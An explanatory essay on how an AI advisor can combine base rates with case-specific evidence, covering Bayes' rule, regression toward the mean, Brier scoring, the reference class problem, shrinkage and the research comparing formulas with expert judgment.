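# When an AI advisor should rely on base rates and when on the facts of the case

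## What are base rates and case-specific evidence, and how do they combine?

When a user asks an AI advisor, such as a chatbot, whether a new restaurant will succeed, the advisor can use two kinds of information. The first is the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a group of comparable cases, called the reference class. Here, it is how often similar restaurants have succeeded. The second is case-specific evidence, which is whatever the user can tell the advisor about this restaurant beyond the fact that it belongs to that group. For example, the founder may have run a kitchen for twelve years, the lease may be cheap, and a hundred people may have already paid for a meal. The same two kinds of information apply when a patient asks whether a headache is serious or an analyst asks how likely a war is.

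In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) called base rates "distributional" information and case-specific evidence "singular" information. For a new novel, the distributional information is how novels sell in general, and the singular information includes its author, style and plot. They noted that a banker judging the earning potential of a small business normally has both kinds.

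The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes base rates for the survival of American businesses. It reports that 50.6 percent of the private-sector establishments that opened in March 2013 were still operating after five years, and 34.7 percent after ten. *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years* (Rim, 2025) gives a similar five-year figure, 51.6 percent, for firms founded in March 2019. Survival rates vary more by sector than by founding year. Ten-year survival was 24.5 percent in mining and oil and gas extraction, 38.2 percent in accommodation and food services, and 50.5 percent in farming, forestry and fishing.

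### Yes-or-no outcomes: Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a consequence of the definition of conditional probability, combines a base rate with evidence. It is simplest in odds. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it will happen divided by the probability that it will not, so 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. The rule needs one more number, the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the outcome will happen than if it will not. Then:

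posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability before one takes the evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards.

Survival is a modest standard, so let success mean that the restaurant earns back the founder's investment within five years. Suppose that 10 percent of comparable restaurants do so, a figure chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The user then reports the hundred meals sold in advance. If advance sales on that scale are three times as common among restaurants that succeed as among those that fail, the odds of success rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25 percent.

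A count gives the same result. Of 1,000 such restaurants, 100 succeed and 900 fail. If 60 percent of the successes and 20 percent of the failures had advance sales, that makes 60 successes and 180 failures. So 60 of the 240 restaurants with advance sales succeed, which is 25 percent. Shares of 30 and 10 percent would also give 25 percent, since only their ratio matters.

The news has more than doubled the restaurant's chances, but the restaurant will still probably fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) separates incremental evidence, which is how much a new fact changes a probability, from total evidence, which is the probability once everything is counted. The likelihood ratio measures the change, and the posterior measures the total. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* gives the example of a drug test that correctly identifies 95 percent of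 heroin users and 90 percent of non-users, so a positive result is 9.5 times as probable for a user as for a non-user. In a population where 3 percent use heroin, even this strong evidence raises the probability that a randomly chosen person is a user to only 22.7 percent.

How little depends on which facts one files under "base rate" and which under "evidence" comes out in another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples. About 0.87 percent of Americans alive on January 1, 2000 died during that year. For a randomly chosen American aged 75 or over, one can look up the death rate of that narrower group, which was 8.2 percent. Or one can start from the whole population and treat age as evidence. Being 75 or over was about ten times as common among those who died as among those who lived, and Bayes' rule turns 0.87 percent into the same 8.2 percent. (For this reason a prior need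 not be a base rate. As Kahneman and Tversky point out, what makes something a base rate is the kind of data it is, whereas what makes something a prior is that it came first. After one update, the posterior serves as the prior for the next.)

In theory, an advisor uses both the base rate and the evidence from the case, multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. The stronger the evidence, the further the estimate moves from the base rate. Evidence equally common among successes and failures has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the estimate for the restaurant at 10 percent, however vivid the evidence is. A ratio of 81 would raise it to 90 percent. Kahneman and Tversky (1973) explain in *On the Psychology of Prediction* that the less accurate one expects a prediction from the case to be, the closer it should be to the base rate, and that one may ignore the base rate only if one expects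 to be infallible.

### Quantities: regression toward the mean

Often the user wants a quantity, such as what the restaurant will take in its second year. The counterpart of Bayes' rule is then:

prediction = group mean + correlation × (case score − group mean)

The correlation is between what the evidence suggests and what actually happens. When it is 0, the evidence doesn't help predict the outcome and the best prediction for every case is the group mean, while at 1 the evidence is perfect and the prediction can match it. The formula uses standardized scores, which express both the evidence and the outcome in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from their own averages.

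Kahneman and Tversky's 1977 procedure avoids the conversion by using the expert's own sales prediction as the case score. An expert who has been more impressed by only one manuscript in twenty will tend to predict sales that only one book in twenty exceeds. In their example, the expert predicts 12,000 copies in a category where the average book sells 4,000. The expert also expects to pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80 percent of the time. Doubling that share and subtracting 1 gives 0.6, which they offer as a crude approximation of the correlation. The corrected prediction is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies.

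The adjustment back toward 4,000 accounts for regression toward the mean, the tendency of cases that stand out on one measure to stand out less on any other measure imperfectly related to it. Firms that did exceptionally well last year will on average do somewhat worse this year, even if nothing has gone wrong at them, because part of their success was luck, which does not carry over.

Evidence also narrows the range of likely outcomes by less than most people would guess. Under standard assumptions, the width of the range for a single case is the width for its class multiplied by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the evidence and the outcome. A correlation of 0.4 leaves 92 percent of the width, and a correlation of 0.6 leaves 80 percent.

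Predictions made this way will hardly ever name a best-seller, as an expert could object. Kahneman and Tversky agree, but they answer that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly predicting that many others will be exceptional, and that in most situations those errors outweigh the benefit. An investor in new companies may have good reason to back one with a 25 percent chance of success, since one exceptional success can pay for many failures, but this doesn't justify believing that the chance is 90 percent. Kahneman and Tversky present the procedure as a suggestion for better practice and note that it had not been systematically evaluated.

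### Two meanings of "anchoring"

Here, to "anchor on the base rate" means to start from it and then move as far as the evidence justifies. For the restaurant, that means starting at 10 percent and ending at 25. The phrase is a little unfortunate, because in psychology anchoring is the error of staying too close to a starting number, even an irrelevant one. In the best-known demonstration, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asked them what percentage of the United Nations' member countries were African. The median answer was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65.

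A true base rate bears on the case, so an advisor is right to start from it, but the advisor may then adjust too little for the evidence. An advisor that starts at 10 percent, learns of the advance sales and goes only to 15 has treated evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 as though the ratio were 1.6. This is under-updating, and anchoring bias can cause it. An advisor can also anchor on the founder's own plan. Kahneman and Tversky observe that people who add a margin for delays to a schedule rarely add enough, because they start from the original schedule.

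### Why the practical question remains

The arithmetic is simple, so the difficulty must lie in the inputs. Reasonable people will disagree about whether to compare this restaurant with all new restaurants or only with those opened by experienced cooks. Some problems have hardly any reference class; Kahneman and Tversky's example in 1977 was the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000.

The likelihood ratio is usually a guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the probability of evidence given a hypothesis as typically easier to find out, and less subjective, than the probability of the hypothesis. That is true of a drug test, which a laboratory can try out on known users and non-users, but much less true of a business plan. To get the ratio for advance sales, somebody would have to find out how common they were among restaurants that later closed. If the ratio could reasonably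 be anywhere from 1.5 to 6, the posterior could be anywhere from 14 to 40 percent. The advisor also learns the facts from the founder, who has chosen which ones to mention and may mention the same one twice.

### Scoring the answers

Judging whether 25 percent was a good answer requires a record of many answers, which can be checked for calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 25 percent of the restaurants given a 25 percent chance of success do succeed. Discrimination means that restaurants that succeed tend to have received higher probabilities than those that fail. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis and Gneiting, 2023) uses a separate diagram for each, because a forecaster can have one without the other.

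The most common overall measure takes in both. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it for rain forecasts: Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an outcome that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. An advisor that states 25 percent scores 0.5625 if the restaurant succeeds and 0.0625 if it fails. (Brier's original formula adds the gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, and so gives figures twice as large.)

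Brier was worried about forecasters who "play the system" by announcing something other than what they believe. A scoring rule that removes the temptation is called proper. In the definition of Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually hold, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. If the forecaster holds probability p and states q, the expected score is

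p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

and the last term vanishes only when q equals p. A rule that looks just as sensible, the plain gap without the square, fails the test. A forecaster who holds 25 percent would expect a gap of 0.375 from saying so and 0.25 from saying zero, and would learn to say zero.

An advisor that knows the true base rate but ignores every fact about the case would state 10 percent every time. The squared gap would be 0.81 one time in ten and 0.01 the other nine, for an average of 0.09. Using case-specific evidence improves on the base rate only if it brings that average below 0.09. In the example of the 1,000 restaurants, advance sales raise the estimate to 25 percent for 240 of them. Of the other 760, 40 succeed, which is 5.3 percent.

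| Advisor | States, with advance sales | States, without | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the base rate only | 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| Under-updates | 15% | 8% | 0.086 |
| Follows Bayes' rule | 25% | 5.3% | 0.083 |
| Overreacts to good news | 60% | 5.3% | 0.112 |

Using a fairly informative fact perfectly improves the score by only about 8 percent. The advisor in the last row, which may have confused the share of successes that had advance sales with the chance of success, would have done better to ignore the facts of the case. Updating too little also worsens the score, but any answer between the base rate and the correct posterior still has a better expected score than the base rate alone. Updating too much is riskier. For restaurants with advance sales, any answer above 40 percent has a worse expected score than an answer of 10 percent.

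*The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (Manokhin, 2026) ranked 21 statistical prediction methods on 30 real data sets. One method was simply to state the base rate for every case. It had the best average rank for calibration (2.07) and the worst for discrimination (20.53). The calibration test mainly checks whether the average stated probability matches the overall frequency, so a constant base rate passes it almost automatically.

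The Brier score splits along the same lines. It equals the base rate times one minus the base rate, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination. The first part, called the uncertainty, depends only on the cases, so it is identical for all five methods compared in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking (2026)*. A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate. For ten-year business survival, where the base rate is 34.7 percent, always answering 34.7 percent scores 0.227, so an advisor that scores 0.15 has gained a good deal of information from the individual cases. If the base rate were 10 percent, always answering 10 percent would score 0.09, and the same 0.15 would be worse than that.

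## Which group should supply the base rate?

The 10 percent in the restaurant example was the success rate of comparable restaurants, and somebody has to decide which restaurants are comparable. Suppose an experienced cook plans to open a noodle bar in a small town. It would be a new restaurant, a noodle bar, a small-town restaurant and a restaurant run by an experienced cook, and each of these classes has its own success rate. Choosing among them is the reference class problem. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) traces the problem to the English logician John Venn and the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach.

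In 1866, Venn imagined a John Smith who is 30, lives in India and has cancer. Suppose that 98 in 100 men of 30 live another year, but only 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer do. Any of these rates could be used for Smith. When one group lies inside another, Venn's rule was to choose the narrower one as long as its members' closer resemblance to the person outweighs the drop in their number. Groups that only overlap troubled him more. Imagine that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people and helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both can be true, but a doctor can't work out from them what to advise an English tuberculosis patient. A sensible doctor would guess that the state of the lungs matters more than the place of birth, but that guess comes from medicine, not from the two statistics.

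Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which one has reliable statistics. Where two classes overlap and nobody has counted the cases that belong to both, he thought one can only collect more data. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, describes both points as the common view and argues against the second.

### Does every theory of probability have this problem?

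Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects rival definitions of probability as well as the frequentist one, which defines a probability as how often something happens in a class. On the classical definition, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which the outcome occurs, so someone must first divide up the cases. With two possibilities, success and failure, the noodle bar's chance of success is one half. With three (early success, late success and failure), it is two thirds. On the logical definition, a probability is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim, and a different body of evidence gives a different degree. On the propensity definition, it is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, so someone must decide which features of the noodle bar belong to the set-up.

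Subjectivists take a probability to be a person's degree of belief. A strict subjectivist requires only that degrees of belief be consistent with one another, and so has no reference class problem. But then an advisor would be equally justified in telling the founder 2 percent or 90 percent, and Hájek objects that such a theory leaves unclear why probabilities should guide decisions. If degrees of belief must also be constrained by observed frequencies, the advisor again has to choose which frequencies to use. In a similar debate in the philosophy of medicine, Jonathan Fuller proposed reading medical probabilities as degrees of belief about the individual patient. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that this misidentifies the problem and so doesn't solve it.

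Hájek splits the problem into a metaphysical question and an epistemological one. The metaphysical question is what the noodle bar's probability of success really is. Hájek answers that there are only conditional probabilities, such as the probability given that it is a noodle bar and the probability given that it is in a small town, and that these do not contradict each other. The epistemological question is which of them should guide the founder's decision, and Hájek thinks this question remains. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) instead answers the metaphysical question by arguing that a complete physical theory determines the right reference class, but concedes that an agent may be unable to get the information in practice.

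Höltgen (2026) is more dismissive, writing in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that the problem "is not actually a problem". For Höltgen, every probability comes from a method that simplifies a case into a description and turns the description into a number. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87 percent risk of breast cancer, they presumably described her as a woman with a particular mutation and looked up the rate. Other doctors might have described her differently and given another number. Höltgen judges a method by whether its probabilities add up to the number of events that occur within the sets of cases one cares about. Someone who knows how many events to expect can plan well without knowing which cases they will occur in.

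This is a good reply for anyone who makes many decisions, and a widely used AI advisor answers many questions. But somebody still has to choose the sets of cases that the probabilities should fit, and that choice brings back some of the problem. Of the 1,000 restaurants in the previous section, 100 succeed. An advisor that gives every restaurant a 10 percent chance predicts that total correctly, and so does one that gives 25 percent to those with advance sales and 5.3 percent to the rest. Only the second advisor also predicts the correct number of successes among the restaurants with advance sales.

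### A broad class or a narrow one

Narrowing a reference class makes its cases fit better but leaves fewer of them. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, describe a life insurer that wants to estimate the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. No past customer is identical to Alice in every way, so the insurer has to include people who differ from her. It can choose this group in many ways, each with its own death rate.

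Suppose that the 10 percent is the rate for all new restaurants. The advisor also finds ten small-town noodle bars opened by experienced cooks, and four of those succeeded. Answering 10 percent ignores everything particular about the venture. Answering 40 percent puts a lot of faith in ten restaurants, since a single different outcome would have made it 30 or 50. Shrinkage is the compromise:

estimate = (k × broad rate + successes in the narrow class) / (k + cases in the narrow class)

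Here k is the number of cases the broad rate counts as. If k is 50, the broad rate counts as 50 restaurants with 5 successes. Adding the 4 in 10 makes 9 in 60, or 15 percent. If k is 5, the broad rate counts as 5 restaurants with half a success, and adding the 4 in 10 makes 4.5 in 15, or 30 percent. Statisticians also call this partial pooling, because it lies between merging the small group into the large one and treating it on its own.

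It is tempting to think that k should reflect how many restaurants the broad class contains. It shouldn't. A broad rate drawn from 100,000 restaurants may deserve the weight of only five, because the weight depends on how much the true success rates of different kinds of restaurant vary. If all kinds succeed about equally often, 4 in 10 is probably luck. If some kinds do far better than others, this may be one of them. Under the usual assumption about the shape of that variation (a beta distribution),

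k = m(1 − m)/s² − 1

where m is the broad rate and s is the standard deviation of the true rates across subgroups.

| Spread of true rates between subgroups (s) | Weight of the broad rate (k) | Estimate from 4 in 10 | Estimate from 40 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 percentage points | 50 cases | 15% | 30% |
| 12.2 percentage points | 5 cases | 30% | 39% |

With 100 cases in the narrow class the choice of weight matters less, and with thousands it hardly matters at all.

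With records for forty kinds of restaurant, and ten restaurants of each kind, an advisor can estimate the spread in true rates by comparing how much the observed rates vary with how much they would vary by luck. If every kind had a true rate of 10 percent, luck alone would give the observed rates a standard deviation of about 9.5 points. An observed standard deviation of 15 points implies a weight of 5, and one of 10.3 points implies a weight of 50. Forty groups are too few to reliably distinguish 10.3 from 9.5, so the weight can be quite uncertain even with data. Without data, an advisor has to judge the spread from what it knows of the subject. A cook's experience probably shifts a restaurant's chances somewhat, whereas some genetic mutations shift the risk of a disease enormously, so an observed rate of 4 in 10 deserves more trust in the case of mutations.

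Who picked the narrow class also matters. If every kind of restaurant had a true success rate of 10 percent, about one in 78 groups of ten restaurants would still show four or more successes by chance. A founder who searches through enough descriptions of the venture will find a flattering one. Lawyers have the same worry about statistics in court, where each side can propose the class that suits it. Cheng (2009), in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, proposes settling such disputes with the methods statisticians use to choose between models, which favor models that fit the data well but penalize complexity. These methods would favor a class tailored to the case only if its extra detail improved the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

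### Several plausible classes

Roth and Tolbert retell a puzzle about a rodeo attended by 1,000 people, only 10 of whom paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he paid is 1 percent if he is classed with everyone who attended, 90 percent if he is classed with the Scouts, and 67 percent if he is classed with the Canadians. Roth and Tolbert ask on what basis one could call one class more relevant than another.

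The counts show that Alfred paid. Nine of the ten people who paid were Scouts, so only one was not. Two Canadians paid, so at least one of them was a Scout, and Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. Real cases are rarely this clear, but it helps to check what the counts imply before choosing between the percentages.

When the numbers don't show which reference class is better, an advisor can average their base rates. If one class gives 10 percent and another gives 30, the advisor answers 20 percent. Whether or not the event happens, the squared error of the average is smaller by exactly 0.01 (half the gap, squared) than the mean squared error of the two separate answers. So averaging beats picking a class at random, though it doesn't beat picking the better class if the advisor knows which that is. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019)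 reports that the Good Judgment Project, a team of volunteer forecasters that won a series of tournaments run by the US intelligence community, taught its forecasters to consider several reference classes before the details of the event, and to average when they had several estimates.

Instructions for language models differ on which group to use. A prompt in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which provides practice environments for AI forecasters, tells the model to start from the base rate for "the relevant reference class", as if there were only one. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) tested a prompt that tells the model to think of different classes, estimate a probability for each, and weight them by how informative they are about the case.

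Averaging gives the wrong answer when the classes carry separate information. Suppose that 10 percent of all restaurants succeed, as do 20 percent of those with experienced cooks and 20 percent of those with cheap leases. The average for a restaurant with both is 20 percent. But each fact raises the odds of success from 1:9 to 1:4, a likelihood ratio of 2.25. If the two facts are independent of each other among successes and also among failures, multiplying the original odds by both ratios gives a 36 percent chance of success. If cheap leases go mostly to experienced cooks, the lease adds little and the answer stays near 20 percent. Choosing between these answers requires either data on restaurants with both features, as Reichenbach's view rightly suggests, or a good understanding of how restaurants get cheap leases.

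Thorn nevertheless offers a formula for use when such data are missing. If the outcome has frequency a in one class and b in the other, the probability for a case in both is

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

The formula is based on drawing one case from each class, keeping only the pairs whose outcomes agree, and finding the share of those pairs that are successes. In Thorn's example, 60 percent of the residents of a building's south-facing apartments own cars, and 40 percent of those on the third floor do. The formula gives 50 percent for Robert, who lives in a south-facing apartment on the third floor. It treats 50 percent as neutral, which is harmless there but not for restaurants, whose overall success rate is 10 percent. Two classes at 20 percent would give 5.9 percent, lower than either, although both facts favor success. Treating 10 percent as neutral instead gives 36 percent again.

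A statistical model can weigh many features at once. Logistic regression, for example, estimates how far each feature shifts the odds while allowing for the others, so it can use data on past restaurants to estimate how much a cheap lease adds once the cook's experience is in the model. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, argues that such methods also answer the philosophical question of which class is right, because the right class is defined by all the relevant features, and data can show which features are relevant. Franklin's example is Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker (usually pacifists) and a Republican (usually not).

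Roth and Tolbert argue that models don't avoid the problem, because training a model amounts to finding groupings automatically. Medicine gives them some support. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) points out that valid methods using different risk factors can give the same patient very different risks. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) considers the risk that a man named Sam will die within twelve months, and notes that the answer depends on which background variables one chooses to match him with other people.

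But a model can use several classes at once. Computer scientists call a model multicalibrated for a list of classes if its average prediction is close to the observed rate within every class on the list. Roth and Tolbert explain how to achieve this by repeatedly finding a class where the average prediction is off and shifting every prediction in that class by the size of the gap. If a model predicts 10 percent on average for a class containing a fifth of all cases, and 25 percent of those cases succeed, adding 15 points to each prediction in the class lowers the overall Brier score by 0.15² × 0.2, or 0.0045. Each correction lowers the score by at least some minimum amount, and the score cannot fall below zero, so the process ends.

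Two models that both pass these checks may still disagree. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) uses the disagreement as a test. The method collects the cases where model A's probability is well above model B's. If A averages 30 percent on them and B averages 10 percent, the observed rate cannot be close to both, so at least one model is wrong there, and correcting it improves its score. Repeating this brings the models into close agreement. By Roth and Tolbert's estimate, two models that start with Brier scores of 0.1 or better would need roughly 34,000 cases to agree to within 5 points on 95 percent of predictions. A hospital system that predicts readmissions can collect that many cases, but nobody forecasting wars can. Roth and Tolbert accept that even with enough data, the method doesn't identify the correct probability for any single person.

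Hu, writing about the fairness of risk scores, points out that only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group, because any other predictor is miscalibrated for the group of cases it got wrong. Nobody can identify that group in advance, so this is little reason to stop calibrating models for the groups we can identify. But calibration within one group, such as an age group, doesn't settle what a score implies about a person who also belongs to many others.

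### Events that have never happened

Some outcomes have no record at all. Mellers and colleagues mention a war with North Korea and a cyberattack that leaves the United States defenseless. A count of zero is no reason to answer zero, and the oldest remedy is the rule of succession of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After s occurrences in n trials, the probability that the event will occur in the next trial is

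(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Something that has not happened in ten years has a 1 in 12 chance, or 8.3 percent, of happening next year. This estimate follows from Bayes' rule if one considers every rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely before seeing any data. Shrinkage gives the same estimate if the broad rate is 50 percent and carries the weight of two cases.

Laplace's rule starts from a probability of 50 percent, which is too high for most unprecedented events. If similar events in a wider class happen in 1 percent of years, and that rate deserves as much weight as 50 years of observations, then ten years without the event give an estimate of 0.5 in 60, or 0.83 percent. Laplace's rule gives 8.3 percent, ten times as high. The rule also can't hold for every unprecedented outcome at once, because after ten years the probabilities of thirteen mutually exclusive ones would add up to 108 percent.

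The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. Treating ten quiet years as ten trials gives a 48 percent chance of an event in the next decade, while treating them as one trial gives 33 percent. The rule also assumes that the underlying rate stays fixed. For someone who has lived 80 years, it would give a 1 in 82 chance of dying in the next year, about 1.2 percent, and that figure would fall with every birthday. The actual death rate among Americans aged 75 or over, from the previous section, was 8.2 percent.

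Laplace's rule is best kept for cases where an advisor has nothing else to go on, which is rare. A first war between two particular countries may also be a war between neighbors with a border dispute, or between two nuclear powers, and some of these classes have records. Mellers and colleagues mention the view that every event is in some way unique, depending on how one defines the reference class. Where a wider class has a record, the advisor can take the broad rate from it and use the years of peace between these two countries as the small sample.

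### When the record itself misleads

Adding more cases reduces the chance error in a small sample, but neither more cases nor shrinkage corrects a record that doesn't match present conditions.

The world may have changed during the period used to calculate the base rate. If an event occurred in three of the last 10 years but only one of the 40 years before that, pooling all 50 years gives a base rate of 8 percent a year, while the last 10 alone give 30 percent.

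The pooled figure is right if the underlying rate has stayed the same and the recent cluster is luck. If four events fell at random in 50 years, the chance that three or more would land in the last ten is about 3 percent. But this calculation is valid only if the analyst had a reason to choose ten years before looking at the dates. Someone who notices a cluster first and then chooses a period to fit it will find suspicious clusters in many records where the underlying rate never changed.

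Using the 30 percent figure is justified only if a cause that began about ten years ago is still at work. For border clashes, that cause could be a new government with a claim on the territory. The justification is much stronger if someone could have identified the cause without knowing the count. Even then, the estimate rests on ten cases, so some statistical shrinkage is appropriate.

An advisor that isn't sure whether the rate changed can assign a probability to the change. If every rate is again considered equally likely beforehand, the record is about 5.4 times as probable under a change ten years ago as under a constant rate. An advisor that gave such a change a 10 percent chance before seeing the record should then raise it to about 38 percent. Weighting the two figures by 38 and 62 percent gives about 16 percent for next year. In a field where conditions change quickly, as with forecasts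 of AI progress, the probability of a change deserves more attention than the count. Sometimes a single event dominates the record. Mellers and colleagues put the annual risk of dying in a terrorist attack in the United States at 1 in 3.5 million for 1970 to 2007, a figure that rests mostly on the attacks of September 11, 2001.

The data may also measure something other than what the user asked about. For example, arrest records are often used to estimate offending. Suppose 10 percent of residents in each of two districts commit an offense in a year, and police arrest 40 percent of the offenders in one district and 20 percent in the other. The arrest rates are then 4 and 2 percent. Both understate offending, and they make one district look twice as bad as the other when the two are the same. Collecting more records would make these figures more precise but would not correct the error. Business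 survival figures have a milder version of this problem. An establishment that closes has not necessarily failed, since the owner may have retired, and one that stays open may never earn back the investment.

Finally, outcomes may be visible only for selected cases. Suppose 100 restaurants open, 10 succeed and 90 fail, and a trade magazine's archive covers all the successes but only 30 of the failures. In the archive, 10 of 40 restaurants succeeded, or 25 percent. A restaurant that succeeds is three times as likely to get into the archive as one that fails, so the selection has the same effect on the rate as the advance sales had in the previous section. Here, though, nothing about the founder's restaurant justifies the higher rate. If the advisor knows the ratio, it can divide the archive's odds of success by three to recover the 10 percent.

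Often nobody knows the ratio. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose it approved 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of those borrowers defaulted. The 5 percent default rate is a sound base rate for applicants who would pass the same screening. For applicants in general, the rate could be anywhere from 3 percent, if none of the 400 rejected applicants would have defaulted, to 43 percent, if all of them would have. Acting on forecasts can create the same gap. In Roth and Tolbert's hospital example, the patients with the highest predicted risk of readmission might get free visits from nurses. If the visits work, later records will show these patients doing well, and a model trained on those records may wrongly classify them as low-risk. To learn what would have happened without the visits, the hospital has to assign some visits at random, just as the lender has to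 approve a few applicants it would normally reject.

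## Did formulas beat experts by ignoring the individual case?

An advisor that has a base rate still has to combine it with the facts of the case. Psychologists have long compared two ways of doing this. In clinical judgment, an expert considers the information and reaches a conclusion informally. In the actuarial method (also called mechanical or statistical prediction), a fixed rule or formula turns the information into a prediction. The formulas have usually done at least as well as the experts. They used details of the case too, so their success is not a reason for an advisor to ignore those details and rely on the base rate alone.

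*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study of parole in Pennsylvania. In 1977 and 1978, interviewers saw 1,035 prisoners and rated their prospects and their risk of future crime. The parole board made 743 final decisions, followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one, and granted parole in 84.7 percent of cases. Within a year, about 25 percent of the parolees had failed, for example by absconding or committing a crime. The interviewers' ratings did not predict these failures, and their highest correlation with any outcome was .06. A formula using three facts (the type of offense, the number of convictions, and the number of prison rules broken in the past year) reached .22, although the interviewers had such background facts too.

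A correlation of .22 is weak. An advisor that gave every parolee the 25 percent base rate of failure would have a Brier score of 0.1875, and the formula would lower that by only about 5 percent. The base rate is the same for every parolee, so all of that improvement comes from facts about individuals.

### What the comparisons found

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the question famous in a 1954 book that reviewed about 20 comparisons of formulas with experts. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the formula equaled or beat the experts in every one. The earliest comparison they know of dates from 1928, when the sociologist Burgess scored 3,000 Illinois parolees by counting how many of 21 factors were in their favor. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better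 than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed the later research in *Science* in 1989 and again favored the formulas.

Grove and four colleagues then searched for every study in English since the 1920s that compared the two methods on health or human behavior. They found 136 studies with 617 comparisons, and took the median difference within each study as its result. A method won a study if its advantage was at least as large as the difference between 50 and 60 percent correct. By Grove and Meehl's count, formulas won 64 studies (47 percent), experts won 8 (6 percent), and the other 64 were roughly ties. The full report, published in 2000, put the average advantage of formulas at about 10 percent. The eight studies that experts won had nothing obvious in common, and experts' experience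 and years of training made little difference to how they did against the formula.

Ægisdóttir and colleagues published a narrower meta-analysis in 2006, which covered only mental health practitioners and drew 92 effect sizes from 67 studies spanning 56 years. Formulas were somewhat more accurate than practitioners overall, and 13 percent more accurate in the most rigorous group of studies, which supplied 48 of the effect sizes. The two meta-analyses probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analyses would be.

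Formulas and experts tied in nearly half of Grove's studies, so "formulas beat experts" is a slight exaggeration. Grove and Meehl would favor the formula in a tie, because it usually costs less than a meeting of experts. That is sensible for a hospital, but the saving matters less for an AI advisor, because reading a file costs it almost as little as applying a formula.

### What the winning formulas used

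In a 1976 study that Dawes and colleagues summarize, loan officers looked at financial information on 60 firms and predicted which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74 percent of the time, and a statistical method was right 82 percent. Half of the firms failed, so an advisor with only the base rate would have been right 50 percent of the time, far less often than the loan officers.

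A formula can depend on an expert's observations of the individual case. In a 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and also rated overall severity. The overall rating had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine feature ratings modestly predicted survival. The pathologists had seen useful information in the slides but failed to combine it well in their heads.

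Meehl asked how information should be combined, and a formula can include a psychiatrist's impression as easily as a test score. Wittman's 1941 scale for predicting the results of electroshock therapy included some very interpretive judgments, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Based on the figures Grove and Meehl reprint, the scale predicted the correct outcome category, out of five, for about 81 percent of 343 patients, compared with 45 percent for the psychiatric staff.

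Meehl, then 75, was another example. An actuary would start with the death rate for white men of that age, raise it for a damaged heart valve, lower it for a daily five-mile walk, and raise it again for an enlarged heart. Each step uses a fact about Meehl, and other people's records determine how far the estimate moves. The research supports weighing the facts of a case this way, not ignoring them.

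### Why consistency helps

The exact weight a formula gives each fact matters surprisingly little, so finding the best weights is probably not why formulas win. Dawes showed in the 1970s that simple linear models, which add up the relevant facts with rough or equal weights, predict nearly as well as carefully fitted ones as long as each fact counts in the right direction. Suppose the best weights for three standardized facts are 3, 2 and 1, and each pair of facts has a correlation of .3. Equal weights then give scores that correlate .97 with the best possible scores. If the best scores correlated .22 with the outcome, the equally weighted scores would still correlate .21 with it.

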